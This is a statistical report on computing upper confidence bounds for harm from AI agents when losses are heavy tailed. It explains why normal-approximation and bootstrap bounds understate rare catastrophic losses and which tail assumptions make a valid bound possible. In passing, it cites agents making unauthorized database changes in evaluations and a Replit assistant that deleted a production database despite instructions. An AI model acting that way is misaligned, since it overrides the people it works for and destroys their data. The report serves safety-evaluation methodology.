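# Confidence bounds on harmful AI behavior when losses are heavy tailed

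## Harm rates, average losses and upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound on harmful AI behavior is a number, computed from a limited set of test runs, that is at or above the true level of harm with a stated probability. Developers and regulators need such bounds because a system does far more in use than in testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries a day. Statisticians have had a reliable bound since the 1930s for runs that are counted simply as harmful or harmless. A reliable bound is much harder to get when a few rare runs cause most of the harm, because the usual formula treats the average of many runs as normally distributed and can then give a figure far below the truth. There are several alternatives to that formula, and each requires an assumption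 about how bad the worst runs can be.

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) 1,000 tasks in a copy of a company's customer-service database. After each run, the evaluator compares the database with its earlier state and scores the damage. The score is zero if the agent changed only what the task called for, and larger if it deleted a record or altered a contract without authority. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, with 2,128 runs across nine models. Khurdi graded unauthorized changes by severity and, where the database held prices, in dollars.

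The number for one run is its loss. A loss is never negative, and zero means no harm. The harm rate is the probability that a run has a loss above zero. The mean loss is the true average loss per run, which the evaluator would approach by running the agent again and again under the same conditions. One equation connects them:

mean loss = harm rate × average severity of harmful runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score the safety of agents. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) splits the harm rate into the probability that the system fails and the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and hurts someone. It also limits the calculation to severities with a meaningful average, such as money, hours of outage or the number of people affected. Grades like "low" and "high" can't be averaged until someone decides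 how many low harms equal one high harm.

### What the 95% refers to

An evaluator observes only a sample, not the true harm rate or mean loss. An upper bound is a number computed from that sample that is meant to be at or above the true value. The failure probability, δ (delta), is the allowed chance that the bound falls below the true value, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% bound. Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the bound is at or above the true value, and it can differ from the intended 1 − δ. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated yes/no tests with 100 questions and found that "95%" intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

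The 95% is a property of the procedure. Before testing starts, the evaluator can say that the procedure has at least a 95% chance of yielding a bound at or above the true mean loss. Once the runs are in and the bound is, say, 0.8, the true mean loss either exceeds 0.8 or does not, and the theory assigns no probability to either case. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for treating the procedure's 95% as the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of the theory, on whether a computed interval has that probability: "The answer is obviously in the negative." An evaluator who wants a probability for the particular bound must add a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each possible value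 was before the test. The 95% also depends on every assumption behind the calculation being correct, as the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses.

### The exact bound for yes/no scores

If an evaluator records only whether each of n independent runs was harmful, and the harm rate is p, the number of harmful runs follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j harmful runs is C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of n. Only p is unknown, so the calculation needs no approximation.

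Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, turned this into confidence limits. Suppose k of the n runs were harmful. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a count of k or fewer becomes. The upper bound U is the harm rate at which that probability has dropped to exactly δ:

Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

If every run was harmful, U is 1. Otherwise, a computer can solve the equation for U. If 20 of 1,000 runs were harmful, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%.

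With no harmful runs at all, only the term for j = 0 remains, and the equation can be solved by hand:

(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 0 failures in 300 runs and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. As a check, an agent that does harm in 1% of its runs has a 0.99^300 chance, or 4.9%, of completing 300 runs without harm.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − U) = −ln(1/δ). For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the 95% bound after n clean runs is about 3/n. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. Depending on their size, these series were compatible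 with injury rates of 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, so it is conservative. The difference is slight unless there are very few runs. For zero events in five trials, Khurdi gives an exact limit of 45.1%, while the rule gives 60%.

AI evaluations of ordinary size therefore support only modest claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, bounds the harm rate at 0.57%. Pushing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and pushing it below 0.1% takes 2,995, about ten times as many. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for the false alarms of a detector of AI-written text.

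Comparing published upper limits requires knowing whether each comes from a one-sided or a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is higher than that of a one-sided 95% interval. With 0 failures in 300 runs, the upper limit is 1.2% for the two-sided interval and 1% for the one-sided interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form for the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully.

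The Clopper-Pearson bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ for every harm rate and every number of runs. The following proof is similar to the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026). Let p be the true harm rate, and let k be the observed number of harmful runs. The bound falls below p only if, at rate p, the probability of k or fewer harmful runs is less than δ. Let m be the largest k for which this is true. The bound then fails exactly when the evaluation produces m or fewer harmful runs, which happens with probability less than δ. If no such k exists, the bound cannot fail.

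Coverage is often well above 95%, because harmful runs come in whole numbers. With 300 runs and a true rate of 1%, the bound fails only when no run is harmful, so its coverage is 95.1%. If the true rate is 0.9%, the bound never fails, since it is 0.99% even when no run is harmful. Bowyer and colleagues consider this caution wasteful and prefer intervals whose coverage is close to 95% on average. For safety claims, guaranteed coverage of at least 95% is usually worth the extra width, and according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals because of this guarantee.

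### When harms differ in size

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each do harm in 2% of their runs. Every harmful run of agent A has a loss of 1, perhaps a misfiled case that a clerk corrects in a minute. Agent B's harmful runs also have a loss of 1, except for one in 40, which has a loss of 1,000. The average severity of a harmful run is therefore 1 for agent A and 25.975 for agent B, and the mean losses over all runs are 0.02 and 0.5195. Agent B does about 26 times as much damage per run on average, but an evaluator who only counts harmful runs cannot tell the two agents apart, however many runs the test includes.

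Rabanser and colleagues make the same complaint about success rates, in which a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files count equally. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The way a model is trained can also change how severe its failures are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded unsafe answers on a four-level scale of harmfulness and found that those from models with a newer form of safety training were less harmful, with less detail that someone could act on.

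When an evaluation measures severity instead of giving yes/no scores, a single run can change the average greatly. A yes/no score is at most 1, so one run in 1,000 can shift the average by no more than 0.001. A monetary loss has no fixed maximum, and one run with a loss of 1,000 shifts the average of 1,000 runs by 1. Weighted scores can cause the same problem. An evaluator who deliberately tests risky situations more often than they arise in use has to multiply each score by a correction factor, and a few of those factors may be enormous.

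The scale used to measure severity partly determines whether extreme values appear. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts only four times as much as the mildest. In Khurdi's evaluation, one run wrongly reassigned 189 cases and was still graded "low", because each run is graded by its worst single change, regardless of the number of changes. Scores like these are easy to bound, but the bound applies to the average score, and the amount of money or number of people affected may have a very different distribution.

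Three quantities describe how far losses spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean loss, and the standard deviation is its square root. The second moment, written v, is the average squared loss, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. For a yes/no score with harm rate p, the second moment is p and the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For a loss without a ceiling, both can be arbitrarily large.

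In this report, losses are heavy tailed when rare values are so large that they account for much of the mean or variance. Probability theorists usually reserve the term for distributions in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A loss with a fixed maximum can't meet that definition, but it can cause the same problems in a sample of realistic size.

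### The running example

The running example is Agent B, with 1,000 independent runs. The table shows how much each possible loss contributes to the mean and the second moment.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5195 | 500.0195 |

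The variance is 500.02 − 0.5195² = 499.75, and the standard deviation is about 22.4, or 43 times the mean. Runs with a loss of 1,000 account for 96% of the mean loss and nearly all of the second moment, but occur only once in 2,000 runs on average. An evaluation of 1,000 runs has a 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%, chance of containing none of them and about a 30% chance of containing exactly one.

Two possible evaluation results illustrate these cases. The clean sample has 20 losses of 1, and the one-disaster sample has 20 losses of 1 plus one loss of 1,000. All other losses in both samples are zero.

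| | Clean sample | One-disaster sample | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 20 (2.0%) | 21 (2.1%) | 2.0% |
| 95% upper bound on the harm rate | 2.9% | 3.0% | |
| Average loss | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.5195 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 31.6 | 22.4 |

The Clopper-Pearson bound works in both samples and barely changes between them. The average loss is 26 times too low in the clean sample and about two times too high in the one-disaster sample. An evaluator with the clean sample cannot tell from the data that anything is missing, because the sample looks exactly like a typical one from agent A.

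These calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the agent. Khurdi loaded a fresh database before every run so that damage from one run could not carry over into the next, but tasks written from a common template can still fail together. Matching real use is harder than making runs independent, and Kaur points out that without this match, a clean test places no upper limit on harm in deployment. The evaluator must also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good requires a different kind of bound. The running example meets all of these conditions by construction, so when a bound on its mean loss fails, the heavy tail and the method are responsible.

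## How the normal approximation understates risk

The usual upper bound on a mean loss is the sample average plus a multiple of its standard error. The standard error is the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and it estimates how far the average tends to lie from the true mean. For a one-sided 95% bound the multiple is 1.645:

U = x̄ + 1.645 × s/√n

Here x̄ is the average loss in the sample, s is the sample standard deviation and n is the number of runs.

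The multiple comes from the central limit theorem. Suppose the runs are independent and share one distribution with true mean μ and a finite standard deviation σ. As n grows, the distribution of √n(x̄ − μ)/σ approaches the standard normal, whatever the shape of the runs' distribution. A standard normal variable falls below −1.645 with probability 5%, so for large n the average lies more than 1.645 × σ/√n below the true mean in about 5% of evaluations. The evaluator does not know σ and uses s instead, which Slutsky's theorem justifies in the limit because s converges to σ as n grows. Neither theorem gives a number of runs at which the approximation becomes accurate.

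*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for language model evaluations. The evaluation framework Inspect computes them by default, and *evalci* (2026) packages Miller's methods as a Python library. Miller says the central limit theorem applies to any scores with "finite variance and a large number of questions". The running example appears to meet both conditions, since its variance is finite and 1,000 runs is more than the number of questions in many AI benchmarks.

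### Why the average and the error bar fail together

In the clean sample, the standard error is 0.14/√1,000 = 0.0044, and the bound is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0044 = 0.027. The true mean loss is 0.5195, about 19 times the bound. In the one-disaster sample, the standard error is 1.00 and the bound is 2.67, about five times the true mean.

The error bar is meant to allow for samples whose average happens to be low. In normally distributed data, a sample's average and standard deviation are independent, so a low average doesn't tend to come with a narrower error bar. When losses are heavy tailed, the same rare runs raise both. A sample that misses those runs has a low average and a small standard deviation, so the upper bound is lowest when the average is most misleading. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, points out that in skewed data the correlation between the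 average and the standard deviation does not shrink as the sample grows.

In the running example, the bound covers the true mean loss of 0.5195 in only 39.4% of evaluations, although it is meant to do so in 95%. An evaluation of 1,000 runs has a 60.6% chance of containing no loss of 1,000. The bound then almost always falls below the true mean, because reaching it would require nearly half of the runs to have a loss of 1, and the probability of that loss is only 0.0195 per run. If the evaluation contains at least one loss of 1,000, the average alone is at least 1, so the bound covers the true mean.

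For agent A, whose harmful runs all have a loss of 1, the same formula has a coverage of about 94% at 1,000 runs.

### How coverage changes with more runs

Let K be the number of losses of 1,000 in an evaluation of n runs. These losses contribute 1,000K/n to the average. They also dominate the standard deviation, which is close to 1,000√(K/n), so the standard error is close to 1,000√K/n. The small losses add about 0.02 to the average and to the true mean alike, and can be left out of the comparison. The bound then covers the truth when

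(1,000/n) × (K + 1.645√K) ≥ 0.5

or, after multiplying both sides by n/1,000, when

K + 1.645√K ≥ 0.0005n

The right-hand side is the expected number of losses of 1,000, which is 3 at 6,000 runs. One large loss gives 2.65 on the left and two give 4.33, so the bound needs at least two, which has a binomial probability of 80%. At 40,000 runs the expected number is 20. Thirteen large losses give 18.9 and fourteen give 20.2, so the bound needs at least fourteen, which has a probability of 93%.

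| Runs | Expected losses of 1,000 | Fewest with which the bound covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 5,200 | 2.6 | 1 | 93% |
| 5,400 | 2.7 | 2 | 75% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 14 | 93% |

The bound's coverage drops by 18 percentage points as the number of runs increases from 5,200 to 5,400. With up to about 5,290 runs, a single large loss is enough to raise the bound above the true value. With more runs, the same loss is averaged over too many runs to do this, so every evaluation with exactly one large loss gives a bound that is too low.

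Dalén (1983), in *How large must the sample size be?*, found similar jumps in coverage at Statistics Sweden, where business surveys often involve a few very large firms. He calculated the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals for populations of zeros and ones. In a population of 300 with 30 ones, coverage was 95.6% with a sample of 29 but 82.6% with a sample of 30. When the sample contained exactly one "one", the upper limit was 0.1016 with a sample of 29 and 0.0980 with a sample of 30, so only the first interval included the true mean of 0.1. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a sample size gives adequate coverage because a slightly smaller one does.

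### The skewness correction

Statisticians have a formula for how far the coverage of the normal bound departs from its target. It uses the skewness γ, which is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³. A normal distribution has a skewness of zero, and a long tail of high values makes it positive. For an upper bound, the coverage is approximately

1 − δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n)

where z is the multiple of the standard error and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, takes this expression from a 1988 paper by Peter Hall, and Hesterberg derives the same correction for the t statistic.

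The running example has a skewness of 44.7. With z = 1.645, the factor 2z² + 1 is 6.41 and φ(z) is 0.103, so the correction is 44.7 × 6.41 × 0.103/(6 × 31.6) = 0.156. This lowers the predicted coverage from 95% to about 79%, which is still about twice the true coverage of 39%.

The expression is the start of a series in powers of 1/√n, whose later terms are small only when γ is small compared with √n. Here γ is 44.7 and √n is only 31.6. Owen also gives the next term, which contains the square of the skewness and lowers the prediction to about 60%. The series also assumes a smoothness condition that integer-valued data such as counts violate, as Owen (2025) explains in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. The losses of 0, 1 and 1,000 violate it too. The formula is more accurate with many runs. At 40,000 runs it predicts coverage of 92.5%, and the true coverage is 93.4%.

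Several rules of thumb turn the skewness γ into a required sample size. William Cochran's textbook rule, which Dalén tested, requires more than 25γ² observations for a 95% interval to be wrong at most 6% of the time. For the running example, that means about 50,000 runs. Owen cites a later rule of (5.66γ)², which gives about 64,000 runs here. Other researchers found that this later rule requires at least 114,000 observations for some highly skewed online commerce data.

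These rules are for two-sided intervals, which hide part of the problem. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) shows that skewness distorts one-sided tests but cancels out, to first order, in two-sided ones. The effects cancel because positive skewness makes the upper limit fail too often and the lower limit too rarely. With 40,000 runs of the running example, the two-sided 95% interval covers the true mean 94.8% of the time, but most misses are in the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation, with the true mean above the interval in 3.9% of evaluations and below it in only 1.3%.

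A one-sided standard is much more demanding. Hesterberg asks that the failure probability on each side be within 10% of its target. Skewness makes the central limit theorem take effect slowly, so even for the exponential distribution, whose skewness is only 2, a standard 95% interval needs about 5,000 observations to meet this criterion. With the same tolerance, the one-sided 95% bound in the running example may fail at most 5.5% of the time, which takes about 970,000 runs by the first-order formula.

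All of these calculations use the true skewness, which an evaluator does not have. The clean sample has a skewness of 6.9, for which Cochran's rule would give a minimum of about 1,200 runs instead of 50,000. The evaluator would conclude that 1,000 runs were nearly enough. Even the sample with one disaster has a skewness of only 31.6. Dalén warned that the sample skewness can be considerably biased in exactly the cases where someone would want to use it.

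Correcting the bound has the same problem. Hesterberg's interval replaces the multiple z with z + γ(1 + 2z²)/(6√n), where γ is the sample's own skewness. In the clean sample, this raises the multiple from 1.645 to 1.88 and the bound from 0.027 to 0.028.

### Why the bootstrap fails too

The bootstrap is a common alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. A computer draws n losses at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It records their average and repeats this thousands of times. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the 95th percentile of these averages as the upper bound. Miller reports that evaluators often compute standard errors by bootstrapping, but he considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages.

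A bootstrap resample can contain only losses from the original sample. Every resample of the clean sample therefore consists of zeros and ones, and the percentile bound is at most 0.028. A more refined version, the bootstrap t, measures how far each resampled average lies from the original average in units of the resample's standard error, and gives a bound of about 0.029. Both bounds fail in every evaluation that misses the losses of 1,000, so their coverage at 1,000 runs is at most about 39%.

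The bootstrap t is an improvement when the sample represents the tail. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, the bootstrap t needed 101 observations to meet his one-sided standard, compared with 2,383 for the percentile bootstrap and 4,815 for the ordinary t interval. The percentile bootstrap makes only about a third of the necessary correction for skewness. These gains come from using the observed losses better, which doesn't help when the important losses are missing from the sample.

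*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) tests the bootstrap on a related problem, estimating the probability, about 1 in 100,000, that a sum of random inputs exceeds a high threshold. With normally distributed inputs, the 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true probability more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 data points. With inputs from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, coverage was far too low with fewer than 10 million data points. This is because a heavy-tailed sum usually becomes extreme through one enormous input, and resampling cannot produce such an input if the data set doesn't contain one. Resampling works better for light-tailed sums because they usually become extreme through many somewhat high inputs, which it can reproduce.

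If the variance is infinite, collecting more data does not fix the method. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) notes that the ordinary bootstrap of the sample mean is then invalid, and tries resamples smaller than the original sample as a remedy. Smaller resamples still contain only observed values, so they do not help an evaluator who starts from the clean sample.

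### Evidence from yes/no evaluations

The most direct study of the normal approximation in AI testing, by Bowyer and colleagues, concerns yes/no scores. They drew 100 values of a model's true success rate and generated 200 data sets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations per experiment. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated each experiment five times. The 92.5% coverage at 100 questions, mentioned earlier, comes from the experiment with independent questions. The bootstrap's coverage was also well below its target in small samples.

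The normal approximation fails when all answers have the same score. If no run is harmful, the sample standard deviation and standard error are zero, so the upper bound on the harm rate is also zero. Ten harmless runs would therefore be treated as proof that the system never does harm. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. Bootstrap intervals also have zero width in this case, because every resample is identical to the original.

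The average coverage of 92.5% probably understates the difficulty for safety tests. The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the data sets involved rare events. If the harm rate is 0.1%, an evaluation of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful run. The normal upper bound is then zero, which is below the true rate, so its coverage is only about 63%.

The normal approximation's error is easier to notice and fix for yes/no scores than for losses of different sizes. When a yes/no test records no failures, the approximation gives an upper bound of zero, which is obviously too low, and the exact Clopper-Pearson bound can replace it. When losses vary in size, a sample that happens to miss the rare large ones can give a bound that is too low but looks plausible, and the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to mean losses.

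Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text, with each group's success rate varying around the model's overall rate. Treating such questions as independent usually makes the error bar too narrow, because answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same group. On real results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for the reading test DROP and 1.88 times for MGSM, a set of math problems translated into several languages.

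In the small simulated data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that included the groups did so at every size. Agent evaluations are grouped in the same way when their tasks are written from common templates. Clustering corrects for dependence between runs, but it uses only the deviations in the sample, so it can't account for a loss of 1,000 that never occurred in the evaluation.

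### Where the approximation works

Scores on most benchmarks are far less skewed than losses from rare disasters. If a model is right 70% of the time on a test of 5,000 independent yes/no questions, the skewness of its score on each question is −0.87, and the first-order correction changes the coverage of the upper bound by less than 0.2 percentage points. Miller's advice is sound for tests of this kind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but they object to using it on small, specialized ones.

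Measurements on real model scores support this distinction. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 19 models on each of 24 tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to the observed results for each model and task, treated it as the truth, and drew up to 10,000 artificial samples from it at each sample size. Coverage reached 92.5% with about 25 images in a typical case when the score was the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, which lies between 0 and 1. It took about 75 images when the score was the average distance between the regions' boundaries, which has no fixed maximum and is much more skewed. Across the scores used to judge predicted regions, skewness explained about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached its target, and the worst failures often involved outliers.

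Those sample sizes are encouraging, but the method cannot detect the failure in the running example. The simulated truth is a smoothed copy of the observed results, so an extreme result missing from the test set is also missing from the distribution used to check the intervals. Someone who applied the procedure to the clean sample would be simulating something close to agent A, and would find that the normal bound works well.

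Requiring a larger minimum sample size would not solve the problem either, because the number of runs needed depends on the unknown distribution. The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* prove this for the t-test with a simple construction. A rare value occurs with probability 1 − c^(1/n), where n is any number of runs and c is any probability below 1, so a sample of n runs misses it with probability c. For 1,000 runs and c = 0.9, the rare value occurs about once in 9,500 runs. If the loss of 1,000 were that rare, the true mean loss would be about 0.125, a typical bound would still be about 0.027, and coverage would be only 10%. The variance is finite in every such case, so the central limit theorem applies and the normal bound would eventually reach 95% coverage, but the evaluator cannot tell from the sample how many runs that would take.

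## Why every upper bound on average loss needs a tail assumption

The normal approximation and the bootstrap fail in the running example because the sample often misses the losses that contribute most to the average. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no method can bound a mean from a finite sample without an assumption about the tail, meaning how large the extreme values can be and how often they occur.

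Suppose a method turns n independent test losses into an upper bound U that is at or above the true mean loss with probability at least 1 − δ for every loss distribution with a finite mean. The theorem implies that U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever agent the evaluator tests. With δ = 0.05, such a method gives an infinite bound in at least 95% of evaluations, even for an agent that never does harm. The evaluator could get the same 95% guarantee without running any tests, by reporting infinity at random 95% of the time and zero otherwise.

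### How a hidden loss defeats any method

The proof compares two agents that nearly always produce the same test results. The first can be any agent, with mean loss μ. The second behaves like the first with probability 1 − ε and has a loss of M with probability ε, so its mean loss is (1 − ε)μ + εM. For any target m above μ, and for any ε, however small, one value of M makes this mean equal to m:

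M = (m − (1 − ε)μ)/ε

A test of n runs misses the loss of M with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the results then look exactly like results from the first agent. The method is valid for the second agent, whose mean is m, so it may give a bound below m with probability at most δ. Therefore

(1 − ε)^n × (probability that U < m for the first agent) ≤ δ

Now let ε shrink toward zero while M grows to keep the mean at m. The factor (1 − ε)^n approaches 1, so the bound U for the first agent is below m with probability at most δ. Since m can be any number, U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

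Agent A's harmful runs all have a loss of 1, and the normal bound after 1,000 runs is typically about 0.027. A cautious evaluator might multiply this by 100 and report 2.7. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, considers a hidden value with probability 1/n², which is one in a million for n = 1,000 runs. If agent A also had a loss of 10 million with that probability, its mean loss would be 10.02. A test of 1,000 runs would miss that loss with probability 99.9%, so the reported 2.7 would nearly always be too low. A larger safety factor does not help, because the hidden loss can be larger still. With a factor of 10,000, the bound is 270, but a hidden loss of 1 billion with the same probability gives a mean of about 1,000.

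Every agent in this example has a largest possible loss, so its variance is finite, but the evaluator has no known limit that covers all the agents. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, point out that the theorem holds even if every distribution has finite moments of all orders. In their starker version, a method that is certain to give a finite interval for even one distribution has a worst-case coverage of zero. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, state the same result for distributions with a finite but unknown variance.

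Testing until the results look convincing does not avoid the problem, because the original theorem allows the statistician to decide after each observation whether to continue (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). Replacing the bound with a yes/no test of whether the mean exceeds some limit does not avoid it either. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi 2026), a one-sided test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% for all distributions with a finite mean has at most a 5% chance of detecting any alternative.

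Hammouda and colleagues give ordinary examples of rare values that account for most of the variance, including very rare catastrophic claims in an insurance portfolio and the errors of a satellite positioning system that sometimes loses its connection. A loss that occurs once in a million runs is therefore less contrived than it may look. Such values belong to the population, so a statistician who deletes them as outliers estimates a different mean.

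The theorem rules out upper bounds on average loss without a tail assumption, but an evaluator can still find a lower bound because losses cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, the average of non-negative losses is at least 20 times the true mean with probability at most 5%. One-twentieth of the sample average is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on the true mean. For the one-disaster sample, this bound is 0.051. Gat gives a sharper method and applies it to death counts from 47 survey clusters in Iraq, which averaged 6.4. The better of his two 97.5% lower bounds was 2.8, compared with 4.0 from the normal approximation.

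### Assumptions that restore a bound

The proof requires two things of the set of distributions that the evaluator considers possible: it must include a distribution for every mean, and it must contain every mixture of two of its members. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* notes that the set of distributions with finite variance meets both conditions, so assuming finite variance does not help. A useful assumption sets a numerical limit on how much a loss can add to the mean if it is rare enough for the test to miss. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, these are losses with a probability of up to about 0.003 per run, which the test has at least a 5% chance of missing.

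The simplest tail assumption is a cap B, a known maximum for the loss of a single run. A hidden loss with probability ε can then add at most εB to the mean. Because the cap excludes every larger loss, it needs a justification from outside the sample. If the loss is the money an agent pays out, a hard spending limit on its account is a good justification. A fixed scoring scale, such as that of Rabanser and colleagues, also provides a cap, but only on the score. The cap must apply to the same quantity as the bound, so a $1,000 spending limit would not work if the loss included the cost of a leaked customer file.

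A cap on losses makes valid bounds possible, but the normal formula is still invalid. Romano and Wolf show that even for values between 0 and 1, the worst-case coverage of normal and bootstrap intervals is zero, because a sample of all zeros gives an interval with no width. They also construct an interval for such values that always has at least its stated coverage and, in large samples, is about as narrow as the normal one.

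When a harm has no obvious maximum, the evaluator may assume a limit on the second moment v. A loss of M with probability ε contributes εM² to the second moment, so M can be at most √(v/ε), and the loss can add at most √(vε) to the mean. If v is at most 500, the hidden loss that occurs once in a million runs can add only 0.022 to the mean, not 10. Losses of any size remain possible if they are rare enough. For example, a loss of 10,000 can occur at most once in 200,000 runs. A limit on the variance works almost the same way.

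Claims records from comparable work might justify a value for v. A cap B on the loss, together with a limit on the mean loss, might also justify one, because v is at most B times the mean. Often there is no such evidence. Zhu and Duchi mention insurance losses, medical expenses and repair times as data that may have no credible limit on the values or their variance.

In *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012) prefer a limit on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For a loss that is usually zero and rarely some fixed amount, the kurtosis is roughly 1 divided by the probability of that loss. The agent in the running example has a kurtosis of about 2,000, because a loss of 1,000 occurs once in 2,000 runs. A limit of 50 would exclude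 that agent and any other whose variance comes almost entirely from losses that occur much less often than once in 50 runs.

Hickernell and colleagues give two reasons for limiting kurtosis rather than variance. First, a kurtosis limit stays the same if the evaluator measures losses in cents instead of dollars, whereas a variance limit has to change. Second, over a wide range of cases, a kurtosis limit that is 10 or 100 times too high hardly increases the number of simulations their procedure needs, while overstating the variance tenfold multiplies that number by ten.

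These advantages matter most when an evaluator can easily do many runs. With 1,000 runs and a failure probability of 5%, the method for bounding the variance requires a kurtosis below about 54. For a kurtosis of 2,000, it needs nearly 38,000 runs to give any finite limit. An evaluator would also need evidence that failures with large losses are not much rarer than the test can detect, perhaps from logs of a far larger number of runs in real use. *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) takes a similar approach, starting from a known limit on the kurtosis and estimating the variance along with the mean.

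If the variance may be infinite, the evaluator can instead assume an upper limit on a lower moment, the average of the loss raised to some power p between 1 and 2. This allows heavier tails than a limit on v does, but the bound then improves more slowly with the number of runs. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that the best achievable error shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/p). Halving the error takes 4 times as many runs with p = 2, 8 times as many with p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many with p = 1.1. Such a limit suits harms whose past records suggest an infinite variance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that the evaluator must know an actual upper limit on the moment before seeing the data.

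The last option is to assume a formula for the whole tail, such as a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x falls as a fixed power of x. Moderately large losses then give information about enormous ones. The assumption rules out a separate cause of harm that produces only extreme losses. For example, an agent might occasionally misfile a case and, for a different reason, very rarely delete the whole database. The 20 losses of 1 in the clean sample contain no information about the deletions. The assumption is more credible when long records of similar incidents fit the formula and the same process produces both moderate and extreme losses.

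### What the plain average already gives

If the evaluator knows a limit on the second moment, the ordinary sample average is enough for a valid upper bound:

U = x̄ + √(2v ln(1/δ)/n)

This follows from an inequality that Maurer (2003), in *A bound on the deviation probability for sums of non-negative random variables*, proved in a few lines. The proof begins with the fact that, for every x ≥ 0,

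e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2

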